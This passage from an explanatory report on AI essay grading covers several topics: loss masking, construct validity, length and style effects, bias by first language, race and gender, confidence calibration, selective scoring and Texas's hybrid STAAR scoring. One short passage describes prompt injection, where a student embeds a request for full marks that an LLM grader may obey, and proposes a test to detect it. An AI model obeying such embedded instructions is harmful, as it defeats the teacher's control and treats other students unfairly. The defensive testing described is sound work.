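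The standard answer is loss masking, which counts the training error only where a human score exists:

loss = Σ mₜ(ŷₜ − yₜ)² / Σ mₜ

Here ŷₜ is the grader's score on dimension t, yₜ is the human score, and mₜ is 1 if there is a human score and 0 if not. Suppose a persuasive essay has human scores of 0.8 for content and 0.6 for organization, and the grader gives 0.6 and 0.7. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, so the loss is 0.025. The grader's narrativity score doesn't count because there is no human score for it. If the developer had filled the empty cell with a 0 and the grader gave 0.5, that cell would add a squared error of 0.25. The grader would then mostly learn to give persuasive essays no credit for narrativity, although no rater had scored them that way.

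Masking prevents this damage but adds no information. The part of the grader that scores "voice" learns only from the 723 essays on the one question that has that dimension. It still produces voice scores for other essays, but there are no human scores to check them against. With 32 training essays, voice was the only dimension on which Choi and colleagues' three techniques together made the grader worse, from 0.549 to 0.528.

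The grader in *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) instead lists every dimension in a fixed order and must write "NaN" (not a number) for those that don't apply to the question, which at least avoids a meaningless score. Sun and colleagues mask score levels rather than dimensions, so when a question has no intermediate level, the grader excludes that option before choosing a score.

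Giving each rubric dimension its own grading layer also leaves each layer with fewer labelled examples. The shared grader in VerAs learns from all 12,460 examples, while each separate layer in VerAs-SEP learns from only 1,666, by Atil and colleagues' count. The number may be even lower, because no report has scores on both rubrics. A layer that served one dimension of one assignment would learn from either the 868 pendulum reports or the 798 Newton reports.

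The grader with a shared layer was better on total scores, but separate layers were at least as good on single dimensions. A shared layer can apply what it learns about complete explanations on one dimension to another, which helps when labels are scarce. However, it has to use the same rule for a dimension that awards a point for each error discussed and one that describes each level in words. The two versions share most of the network, so the comparison tests only the last step.

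Choi and colleagues found that training a grader on essays from other questions helps when a question has very few training essays of its own, but hurts when it has more. With 16 or 32 training essays per question, one grader trained on all eight questions did better than eight separate graders, but with more than 64, the separate graders did better. At 128, the shared grader's QWK was about 0.04 lower, even though it had learned from eight times as many essays.

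### Labels that are missing for a reason

All these remedies work best if the labelled texts are typical of the rest, and often they aren't. Suppose 50 of 100 essays deserve to pass. A teacher has time to score 40 and picks the longest, and 32 of those pass. Of the other 60, only 18 deserve to pass.

A grader trained on the 40 scored essays learns that 80% of students pass. Testing it on more essays picked in the same way hides the problem, because a program that passes everyone would be right on 80% of those long essays, but on only 50% of the whole class and 30% of the unscored essays. Masking and machine-made labels wouldn't reveal the error, and a grader that learns from its own scores could reinforce it.

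The human-labelled roller-coaster essays used for testing were longer than the training essays. They averaged 19 sentences for the first assignment, compared with 16 in training, and 31 for the second, compared with 22. The published accuracies are therefore for longer essays than usual, and Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues found that a long essay gives PyrEval more chances to match a clause to the wrong idea. Accuracy on typical essays could well be higher than the published figures, but measuring it would require labelling some of those essays.

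How people label the essays can also bias a test. For the 120 classroom essays, raters saw PyrEval's feedback and marked it correct or incorrect. This is quicker than labelling from scratch, but it can sway raters towards the program's answer, as it may have done with the engineering instructors. Pearson's planned test for Navvy combines a small set of essays marked by people with essays labelled by a language model that follows the human examples. Pearson will report results for the two parts separately and together, so readers can see whether good results come only from the machine-labelled part.

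Choosing essays at random for human scoring avoids most of these problems, but it yields few examples of rare scores. A developer can add more essays from the ends of the scale for training, as long as the test set stays random. Random selection can't help with work that the researchers removed beforehand. Sun and colleagues left out questions without a sample solution, such as open-ended ones, so their results on new questions apply only to questions that have one.

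## What do graders reward that the rubric does not?

A grader can match human scores without measuring what the rubric describes. Suppose five students write essays of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and a teacher gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A program that divides the number of words by 100 matches every score, so its QWK is 1. If a sixth student makes an excellent argument in 200 words, the teacher gives the essay a 5 and the program gives it a 2. If only one student in a hundred writes like that, the program's QWK is still about 0.98. A student who pads a weak essay to 500 words will also get a 5 from the program.

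Testing specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure its "construct". Construct validity is the extent to which scores reflect that ability and not something that usually accompanies it. Signs of low construct validity include features of the text that predict the machine's scores better than they predict the raters' scores, and groups of students whose scores are consistently too high or too low.

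### Length

Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, argued in a 2014 article, *When "the state of the art" is counting words*, that much of the agreement between commercial scoring engines of the time and human raters came from essay length. He and a group of students also built a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words, and commercial engines gave the results high scores. In a 2002 study, Powers and colleagues invited writing experts to fool e-rater, ETS's own scoring engine. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

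Those engines, like Page's program, scored essays largely from features people had chosen. A language model's score depends on the order and meaning of the words, so Perelman's nonsense should fool it less easily. Length correlates at 0.73 with the human scores on the ASAP 2.0 essays, but in the test by Rangel and Davalos it correlated at only 0.42 with the typical model's scores and at no more than 0.51 with any model's. After they removed the effect of length statistically, the typical correlation between model and human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36. Some correlation remained, so the models were responding to something besides length that the raters also valued.

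Whether the models give length too little weight depends on why raters give longer essays higher scores. Longer essays have room for more reasons and examples, which a rubric may properly reward, but raters may also be impressed by length itself. Agreement statistics can't distinguish these explanations. Across seven essay questions, the models tended to agree more with human raters where the human scores depended less on length (rank correlation −0.86). If raters do reward length for its own sake, a grader that follows the rubric more faithfully will agree with them less.

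Kishore recommends subtracting the human score from the machine score for each text and testing whether the difference grows with length. In simulated data on short messages, the difference grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words. Kishore had built this effect into the data, and none of the usual checks of consistency and agreement detected it. The test can mislead if a grader compresses its scores into a narrower range. Long essays are often strong, and compression lowers the scores of strong essays, so the difference would fall with length even if length had no influence on the grader.

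### Short essays and small mistakes

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) examined which essays language models and human raters disagree about. Three GPT models and three Llama models scored 5,269 essays from ASAP and DREsS with the rubric in the prompt. No model's QWK with the human raters was above 0.34, while the two human raters on ASAP had a QWK of 0.72 with each other.

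The researchers then read the essays on which the models and human raters disagreed most. The models overrated essays that were readable but short and thinly argued, often commenting that the essay had at least addressed the question. They underrated long, well-developed essays with small grammar or punctuation mistakes, which they pointed out in their comments. Human raters seemed to overlook these mistakes. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker flagged, most often in spelling.

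Compression could produce part of this pattern, because weak essays tend to be short and a grader that overrates weak essays will overrate short ones. The comments are better evidence about language mistakes, and they fit the earlier finding by Kucia and colleagues that the best Llama model scored grammar a full point too low. The newest model in Mathew and colleagues' test was GPT-5 mini, so stronger models may behave differently.

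The models gave more praise to essays they scored higher, but they praised different qualities. On one ASAP question, about 60% of GPT-4.1's praise concerned ideas, while about half of Llama 2's concerned style. A comment that fits the score is therefore weak evidence that the model weighed the rubric's criteria as a human rater would.

### Style in university assignments

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each of their 608 psychology test assignments, covering word count, vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion and errors. Human marks correlated reliably with only five features: the use of uncommon words, two readability formulas, grammar errors and spelling errors. The average of the three models' marks correlated reliably with 20, all in the same direction as the human correlations. The models' correlation was stronger than the human one on 28 of the 33 features.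 This pattern was clear at Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge, but at Nottingham the models' correlation was stronger on only 14 features.

Many of these features overlap, so the researchers combined them into six components and used those to predict the marks. The table shows the change in marks associated with a one-unit rise in three of the components, holding the other components and the university constant.

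| Component | Human marks | Average of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Richness of vocabulary | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | +0.01 | +0.34 |
| Length and density of information | +0.98 | +0.84 |

Length appears to affect the machine marks slightly less than the human marks. But the averaged machine marks had only about half to 70% of the spread of the human marks, so length accounted for a larger share of the variation in the machine marks.

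Together, the six components and the university explained 38.5% of the variation in the averaged machine marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. For each model separately, the figure was 32% to 37%. Part of this gap comes from the prompts rather than from style, because they told the models how marks were usually distributed at each university, which helped to separate the universities' machine marks. By a rough estimate from the published averages and spreads, the university alone explained about 12% of the variation in the machine marks and 4% in the human marks, leaving about 26% and 7% for the language features.

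Human marks also contain marker error, which no feature of the text can predict. If these markers were as inconsistent as those in Laming's study of university exams, the same components would explain about 15% to 24% of the variation in error-free human marks. That is closer to the models' figures but still well below them, so the models probably depended more on measurable features of the writing than the markers did.

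There is weaker evidence that the models rewarded something the human markers did not. Corsi and colleagues emphasise that sentence complexity predicted the machine marks but not the human ones. But the estimate for the human marks, 0.01, has a 95% interval of about −0.32 to 0.34, so the human markers may have rewarded complexity nearly as much as the models did.

If models reward style, students have a reason to focus on the style the model prefers instead of the subject. Corsi and colleagues add that a grader influenced by style will become worse at telling assignments apart as students use AI tools to polish their prose. They also note that vocabulary and sentence structure vary with a student's schooling and language background, so rewarding them can favor some groups of students over others.

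### Equal accuracy and equal average error

A grader can match human scores equally often for two groups of students and still favour one of them. Suppose it scores 100 essays from each group and is off by one point on 30 in each. If those 30 scores are all too high for the first group and all too low for the second, exact agreement is 70% for both, but the first group gains 0.3 points on average and the second loses 0.3.

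Two groups can also have the same average error but different accuracy. If the grader gives wrong scores to 30 essays in one group and 60 in the other, with half of those scores too high and half too low, the average error is zero for both groups. But a student in the second group is twice as likely to get a wrong score. Equal average error matters most when schools compare groups or rank applicants, while a student whose result depends on one score is affected more by unequal accuracy.

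Corsi and colleagues' results include a real case, though it concerns types of assignment, not groups of students. At Manchester Metropolitan, the machine's typical error was similar in size for essays, reports, case studies and reflective work, at 7.7 to 9.1 marks. But its marks were on average 6.0 below the human marks for research and lab reports and only 1.4 below for coursework essays. Checking only the size of the errors would have missed this penalty for reports.

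### First language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* by John Maurice Gayed is the largest of the newer studies that compare scoring by first language. Gayed used the Gemma 3 model mentioned earlier, trained on 480 scored essays, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Speakers of 11 languages wrote 1,100 essays per language. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, based on scores from at least two trained raters.

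The grader agreed with the human band on 76% to 80% of essays for every language, which looks like equal treatment. The results within each band were quite different:

| First language | Share with a high human band | Agreement, all essays | Agreement, medium essays | Agreement, high essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 17% | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

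Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, the grader gave higher scores to speakers of four European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the scale from 0 to 5, the difference was 0.21 points in the lowest band and 0.30 to 0.33 points in the medium and high bands. At the boundary between medium and high, the grader tended to place German speakers' essays in the high band and Japanese speakers' essays in the medium band. The mix of writers' languages in the training essays does not explain these differences. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, yet Korean speakers' essays scored low for their band and Spanish speakers' scored high.

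This may not be bias, because each band covers several scores. A medium essay could have earned anything from 2.5 to 3.5, and groups with more high essays probably have more medium essays near 3.5. An accurate grader would therefore give their medium essays higher scores. The published figures fit this explanation well, since ranking the 11 languages by the grader's generosity gives almost the same order as ranking them by their share of high human bands (rank correlation about 0.96). But the same order would appear if the grader and the raters both favoured certain styles of English. To settle the question, we would need the raters' original scores, which are not public, or a new judgement of the essays.

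*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's scoring errors are linked to its ability to infer a writer's demographics. GPT-4o scored 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about a tenth of whom were not native English speakers. In a separate session, it predicted whether each writer was a native speaker. Its predictions were right about 82% of the time, but always answering "native" would have been right about 90% of the time.

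When GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker, its average error was 0.21 points larger on a 1-to-6 scale for non-native writers than for native writers. When it guessed wrongly or answered "uncertain", the difference almost disappeared. The non-native writers it recognised were probably those with the most visible language errors, and such essays may be harder to score whoever wrote them, so the gap does not prove that the model penalised students for being non-native. The comparison also treats the human scores as correct, so it could not detect a bias that the raters shared. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-4 by Yancey and colleagues that found no significant differences by first language or gender.

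### The same answer in different words

Rewriting one answer in several styles avoids the problem of real differences in quality. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote model answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of every answer, with grammar errors, informal language or phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models from 2024 graded the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. The essays lost these points on average:

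| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The penalties in mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero. For essays, the instruction to ignore style clearly did not work. But the study is small, and the researchers wrote all the answers. They did not ask human raters to score the rewritten versions, and teachers given the same instruction might also have deducted points. Some informal versions may also have lost part of the original argument. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that AI scoring underestimates how well students with weaker language skills understand physics.

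A dialect has its own consistent grammar, so it is not the same as informal language. The evidence on dialect here comes from *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), which had models rate tweets for positive and negative traits. Tweets in African American Vernacular English tended to get lower scores for positive traits than tweets in Standard American English. A model with this tendency might also underrate student essays in the dialect, but tweets are very different from essays, and the ratings did not follow a writing rubric.

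### Race and gender

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained the neural network XLNet to score persuasive essays by American students. Human graders gave girls higher scores on average than boys, and White students higher scores than Black students. Both gaps were slightly larger in XLNet's scores. XLNet's internal representations also weakly predicted which group a student belonged to. A scoring model can therefore widen a gap it learned from human scores, even if nobody tells it a student's race or gender.

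Yang and colleagues found little gender difference in GPT-4o's scoring. Its average error was about 0.06 points larger for girls than for boys, and most of their fairness measures showed no significant effect.

There is little evidence on how race labels affect scores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, describing the student once as White and once as Black, and the "White" student got the higher score. A single pair of scores is not enough to distinguish bias from ordinary variation between runs. Schools can easily avoid any bias from labels by leaving them out of the prompt, but cues in the writing itself are much harder to remove.

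### Off-topic, copied and very short answers

Agreement studies provide little evidence about how systems score unusual answers, because such answers are rare. If one answer in 200 is off topic, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Developers therefore need to test systems on such answers deliberately.

An off-topic answer may be a good essay on another subject, and an automated grader can detect the mismatch only if its input includes the question or its training covered that question. Similarly, when a task gives students a passage to discuss, the grader needs the passage to detect copying, because the copied text is fluent and relevant. A very short answer contains little evidence on any dimension, and Mathew and colleagues' results suggest that a language model may give it too much credit for addressing the question. Testing programmes often send such answers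 to a person or give them a code instead of a score.

Incomplete text can also cause large errors. In the TOEFL study, the grader's score differed from the human raters' by two full bands on only two of the 12,100 essays. It gave these essays 4.0 and 4.5, while the human band was low. Both essays broke off mid-sentence. The raters may have penalised an unfinished answer, or the dataset may have lost the end of the text.

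General language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which Perelman's engines were not. The student's answer is in the same prompt as the teacher's instructions, so a student can add an instruction to the grader, such as a request for full marks, and the model may follow it as if the teacher had written it. A network that outputs only a score through a final layer, like VerAs, does not follow written instructions, although strange text can still distort its score.

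Marking where the student's text begins and ends, and telling the model to treat everything inside as work to be scored, reduces the risk but does not remove it. A school can test its set-up by adding such a request to copies of already scored essays. If the copies score higher than the originals by more than the scores vary across repeated runs of the same essay, the grader is rewarding the request.

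## Can a grader tell which of its scores are doubtful?

A grader that makes a fair number of mistakes can still be useful if it flags the scores that are likely to be wrong. A confidence value is the grader's estimate of how likely a score is to match a human's. Selective scoring uses the machine's scores with the highest confidence values and has people score the rest.

Testing companies flagged doubtful machine scores long before language models. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, reports that e-rater withholds a score when its warning flags mark an answer as unscorable, and that Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor sends essays to human raters when its confidence is low. Texas does something similar on its state tests. How much this helps depends on how well the confidence values separate right scores from wrong ones.

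### What selective scoring can gain

Suppose a grader's score matches a human's on 850 of 1,000 responses, and people rescore the 100 responses with the lowest confidence values. If the grader's score matched on 50 of those, it matched on 800 of the other 900, so agreement on the scores that are kept rises from 85% to only 88.9%.

If the confidence values carried no information, the 100 responses would be like a random sample. The grader would be right on about 85 of them and about 765 of the remaining 900, which is still 85%. If the confidence values were perfect, the grader would be wrong on all 100, and its accuracy on the rest would be 94.4%.

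The confidence values in the example help find errors, since half of the scores they flag are wrong, compared with 15% of all scores. But 100 of the 150 errors are among the scores that nobody checks.

Evaluators can make the gain look larger by also counting the human scores. If the reviewers always give the correct score, the combined system is right on 900 of 1,000 responses, or 90%. But sending the reviewers 100 randomly chosen responses would already raise accuracy to 86.5%.

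### Calibration and coverage

A grader is calibrated if its confidence values match its accuracy. Of all the scores with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap. The evaluator sorts the scores into bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of scores in bin b and n is the total. Suppose the 900 scores in the example had a confidence of 0.95 and the other 100 had 0.70. The gaps are 0.95 − 0.889 = 0.061 and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.061 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.075.

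A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence values are useful for routing. A grader that attached 0.85 to every score would have an ECE of 0 here, but its confidence values wouldn't help anyone choose which 100 responses to review. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right score has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for uninformative confidence values and 1 when every right score has a higher value than every wrong one. In the example above, which has only two confidence levels, it is 0.64.

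Coverage at a fixed error rate, the largest share of scores the machine can keep while no more than, say, 10% of them are wrong, is closer to what a school needs to know. In the example, 11.1% of the 900 kept scores are wrong, so coverage at 10% error is below 90%. If the grader was right on 70 of the next 100 least confident responses, sending those to people too would leave 800 scores, with 730 right and an error rate of 8.75%. Coverage would then be at least 80%. If the confidence values were uninformative, coverage at 10% error would be about zero, because any group of scores would contain about 15% errors.

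### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to have a language model give a confidence rating with each score. Corsi and colleagues had each of three models give a rating from 0 to 100 every time it marked one of the 153 university assignments used to choose prompts, about 4,100 times per model.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Most common figure, and how often | Correlation with size of error |
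|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 62 (56%) | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 85 (47%) | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 78 (39%) | 0.113 |

Each model gave nearly the same confidence figure every time. If the figures were useful, higher confidence would go with smaller errors, but Claude's confidence had zero correlation with the size of its errors, and for Gemini and GPT higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Corsi and colleagues left the confidence figures out of their analysis.

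This may be partly because the marks are compressed towards 61. A model that could tell which assignments deserved marks far from 61 could have given them those marks.

Stated confidence worked much better in Burleigh's study at Khan Academy, an online learning organisation. Each of the 2,100 decisions was a yes-or-no judgement of whether a student had met one criterion in a conversation about a maths problem. The reference was the majority view of three experts, who judged every case. The AUC was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini used only three different confidence figures, nearly all close to 100.

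Burleigh then simulated passing the doubtful decisions to a larger model from the same company. With a confidence threshold of 77, Claude Haiku passed 7% of its decisions to Claude Opus 4.6. The combination had a kappa of 0.802 with the experts, compared with 0.819 for Opus alone, and cost 76% less than using Opus alone. GPT-5.4-nano needed a threshold of 80 and passed along 47% of its decisions, because its stated confidence was generally lower than its accuracy warranted. A threshold that suits one model can therefore send too many decisions to the larger model when used with another.

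The larger model, Opus, was also unreliable on the hard cases. On the 139 decisions that Haiku passed on, kappa was 0.21 for Haiku and 0.47 for Opus.

These are easier conditions than most essay marking. The decisions were yes or no, so none could be nearly right, as a mark of 64 can be, and Burleigh included only criteria on which the experts agreed well (a kappa of at least 0.70). The experts still split two to one on 213 decisions. Haiku's average stated confidence was lower on those (83, versus 91 on unanimous ones), but within that group its confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.62. Its confidence identified contested decisions fairly well but was much less informative about which of them it had got wrong.

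### The March 2026 calibration study

In March 2026, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared three sources of confidence on the same student answers. The data came from three public sets: 8,392 long answers in college chemistry, 10,804 short science answers, and 3,559 answers about electronics that averaged ten words. Seven open-weight models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, decided whether each answer satisfied a rubric item. The researchers measured confidence in these ways:

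- For stated confidence, the model gave a figure from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- For output probability, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to the variants of "yes" or "no" at the point where it wrote its verdict.
- For agreement between runs, the model judged the answer five times, and the confidence was the share of runs that gave the majority verdict.

Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on all three datasets, for both small and large models. Its ECE averaged 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement between runs and 0.235 for output probability. The models were mostly overconfident. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers, so average confidence based on agreement was about 0.97, but the majority verdict was right on only about 74% of answers. This gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE for agreement between runs.

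Coverage was low. The table shows the average share of answers that the four large models could keep with no more than 10% errors.

| Answers | Accuracy on all answers | Stated confidence | Output probability | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chemistry | 74–75% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Short science | 78% | 31.0% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| Short electronics | 73–74% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

People would have had to score at least 96% of the long chemistry answers, which are the most like student reports. With errors limited to 5%, the highest coverage for any model and dataset was 19.5%, for Llama 3.3 70B on the short science answers. GPT-OSS-120B was better calibrated on that dataset, with an expected calibration error of 0.081 against Llama's 0.117, but its coverage was only 11.5%.

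Coverage also depends on how accurate the model is. These models were wrong on about a quarter of answers, so a 10% error limit was hard to meet. Claude Haiku was right on 91.7% of Burleigh's decisions, so it could have kept all of them under the same limit. Newer models will probably have higher coverage than the March 2026 study found, even if their confidence values are no more informative.

Thresholds also need care because 86% of the confidence values from stated figures and output probabilities were above 0.8. A natural-looking threshold of 0.5 would therefore send almost nothing to a person. In 24% to 44% of the researchers' tests, depending on the dataset, the relation between stated confidence and accuracy also changed with features of the rubric, question, student answer or model reply. The same confidence value can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy for different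 kinds of answer.

### Output probabilities and sets of scores

A trained grader gives a probability to every possible score, so its confidence costs nothing extra. Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, used a method called conformal prediction to turn those probabilities into a set of plausible scores. It needs a batch of essays with human scores that the grader has not been trained on:

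1. For each essay in the batch, look up the probability that the grader gave to the human score.
2. Find the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.12.
3. For a new essay, keep every score whose probability is at least 0.12.

If the grader gives a new essay probabilities of 0.50 for an 8, 0.30 for a 9 and 0.15 for a 7, the set of likely scores is 7, 8 and 9. If it gives 0.92 to an 8, the set is just 8. About 90% of the sets should contain the human score if the new essays resemble the batch. Essays with more than one score in the set go to a person, and the rest can keep the grader's score.

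The sets performed reasonably well, containing the human score for 88% to 95% of essays on three public datasets. But on an ASAP question scored from 2 to 12, the average set contained 2.7 to 3.5 scores, depending on the model, so a rule that accepted only single scores would probably send most of those essays to human graders. On TOEFL essays with three bands, the average set contained 1.3. The 90% guarantee is also an average over all essays, and sets for an unusual group of students could miss the human score much more often. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a new essay question or a different population of students can invalidate the guarantee altogether.

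Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models*, made a similar measure steadier by averaging the probabilities over 20 slightly cropped or rotated copies of each drawing. Average confidence had a correlation of 0.649 with accuracy. They do not report how many drawings the grader could score without human review at any given error rate.

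The probabilities are often unavailable for general language models. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's interface does not provide them and that OpenAI switches them off for its reasoning models.

### Agreement between repeated runs

*Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) was an early test of using repeated runs to measure a model's confidence. The model graded each answer five times, and the confidence index was the entropy of the five grades, rescaled to range from 0 when all five agree to 1 when all five differ.

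*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such measures on 14 sets of student answers, including ASAP essays, using 14 models and five runs per answer. Entropy ranked best on average at separating right scores from wrong ones, ahead of more elaborate measures that compare the models' written reasons. But its average rank was only 4.7 out of 14, and the best measure depended mostly on the question. Entropy also ignores the distance between scores. Runs of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 have the same entropy as runs of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, although the second set is a much stronger sign that the score is doubtful.

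Repeated runs can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models ran at the setting that minimises randomness and gave nearly the same marks on every run, although those marks were wrong by more than 7 on average. More randomness would spread the marks out, but in the March 2026 study, five runs at an ordinary setting still agreed most of the time.

### The French certification test

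Comparing different models seems more promising, since they may make different mistakes. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, using the TCF, a French test taken for purposes including residence, citizenship and immigration to Canada. They trained eight neural grader designs on 27,683 essays, each scored by at least two people on the six European levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). All eight used CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, and seven added measured features such as error counts and word length.

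They then tested the graders on 961 essays whose reference scores were unusually reliable because 9 to 55 people had rated each essay. The best grader matched the reference level on 67% of the essays. Two human raters picked at random for each essay matched it on 59% and 65%.

To find out where the graders failed, Wilkens and colleagues took the best design from each of four families and compared their results with how often the human raters had agreed exactly:

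| Result of the four graders | Exact agreement between human raters |
|---|---|
| All right | 78% |
| Some right, some wrong | 66% |
| All wrong | 63% |

The graders tended to fail on essays that people also disagreed about. This supports routing by disagreement, because the graders' difficulties came at least partly from the essays themselves. Essays also received more raters when the raters agreed less, up to a maximum of 55, and 87% of the essays that split the graders had all 55.

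The essays that all four graders got wrong are more worrying. Of these, 94% had only nine raters, about the same as the 91% among essays that all four got right. Judged by the number of raters, they looked settled, but raters agreed exactly less often on them, which suggests they were harder. The graders' errors were mostly a single level, so the four probably often gave the same wrong level, and in those cases comparing their scores would not have revealed the error.

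Sending a disputed essay to one person doesn't settle its score either. In the earlier example, suppose a reviewer would give the reference score to only 70 of the 100 doubtful responses. The combined system would then match the reference score on 870 of 1,000 responses instead of 900. The TCF calls in a third rater when its first two differ by more than one level. Doubtful essays in a selective system could also need another rater, which would use up some of the time saved.

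### Errors that all the models share

Routing by disagreement works least well where graders have learned to score in the same way, as the three models in Corsi and colleagues' study seem to have. Baumartz and colleagues replaced two human raters with language models and found that the models tended to agree with each other more than people did. A rule that accepts a score whenever two models match will therefore let through many errors that both models make. Baumartz and colleagues still consider human review necessary.

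One essay in the French study shows how such an error can arise. The candidate typed "è" in place of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could read the text easily, but the grader placed it far too low. Wilkens and colleagues suspect that their best grader relies heavily on spelling mistakes to identify beginners. Another grader that relied on spelling in the same way would confirm the low score. The graders also could not detect off-topic answers. The agency that runs the TCF uses its scoring engine alongside human raters.

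A separate model trained to predict errors could catch some of these cases, because it learns from human scores instead of from the graders' agreement with themselves or each other. Burleigh cites a comparison by Chuang and colleagues in which small classifiers, trained on a language model's internal activity, predicted whether its answer was right better than its stated confidence did. That comparison used small language models and tasks other than scoring student work. An error predictor needs many responses with human scores, and it can't learn about kinds of essays missing from its training examples.

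The most direct check is for people to score a random sample of the responses whose machine scores would otherwise be kept. In the example, 100 of the 900 kept scores are wrong, so a sample of 90 would contain about 10 errors. That would give an estimated error rate of 11%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 19%. Reviewers would correct only those 10 scores, but if they read the responses together, they might notice that several were by students with the same unusual spelling.

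## What happened when US states used automated scoring?

Texas uses selective scoring on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which more than three million students take each year. A 2023 redesign added many more written answers, and that December the state began scoring most of them by machine. The fullest public account of the method is the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the spring 2024 reading and writing tests. It appears to be the latest of its kind, since the agency lists a general technical report for 2024–25 but no later one on automated scoring.

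Each student from grade 3 to English II (roughly grade 10) wrote two short answers and an essay. One short answer was a rewritten sentence, worth one point, and the other was a response to a reading passage, worth two points. The essay rubric has two dimensions, Ideas (0 to 3) and Conventions (0 to 2), and an essay that gets 0 for Ideas also gets 0 for Conventions. Texas adds two raters' scores together, so students see scores from 0 to 6 for Ideas and 0 to 4 for Conventions.

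### How hybrid scoring works

Texas calls its method hybrid scoring. The machine scores every response, and people score some of them again:

1. The engine scores the response and checks whether it needs a condition code, a label for answers that are not ordinary attempts.
2. Six of the nine codes bring an automatic 0, and no person reads the answer. They cover blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish, text repeated over and over, answers that are too short (eight words or fewer for an essay), and essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the passage, question or directions.
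3. The system sends about 10% of the remaining responses to human raters at random.
4. Expert raters score the responses with the other three codes. These flag words the engine did not meet in training, an unusual score such as a high one for a very short essay, and answers that resemble those raters have refused to score.
5. Human raters also score the responses on which the engine's confidence is in the lowest 10%.

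The human raters do not see the engine's score, and their score always replaces it. Two people score each essay sent to the raters. If their scores differ by more than a point on either dimension, an expert decides the score. Most short answers sent to the raters get one reader, and 25% get a second. People score all the Spanish-language tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

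The engine uses measures of meaning and of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety. For essays, the testing company Cambium Assessment trained one model to predict the first rater's score and another to predict the second's, then combined their probabilities to find the most likely total. Suppose the first model gives an essay a 0.7 chance of a 2 for Ideas and a 0.3 chance of a 1, while the second gives a 0.6 chance of a 2 and a 0.4 chance of a 3. The chance of a total of 4 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Totals of 3 and 5 have chances of 0.18 and 0.28, so the student gets a 4.

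The confidence value comes from probit regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether the engine's score matches the final human score:

probability of a match = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a pattern in the models' outputs, each b is a weight learned from responses with human scores, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.50 and a sum of −1 gives 0.16. The system routes responses by rank rather than by the probability itself. If the cut-off works as intended, people read about a tenth of the responses to every question, including questions the engine scores badly.

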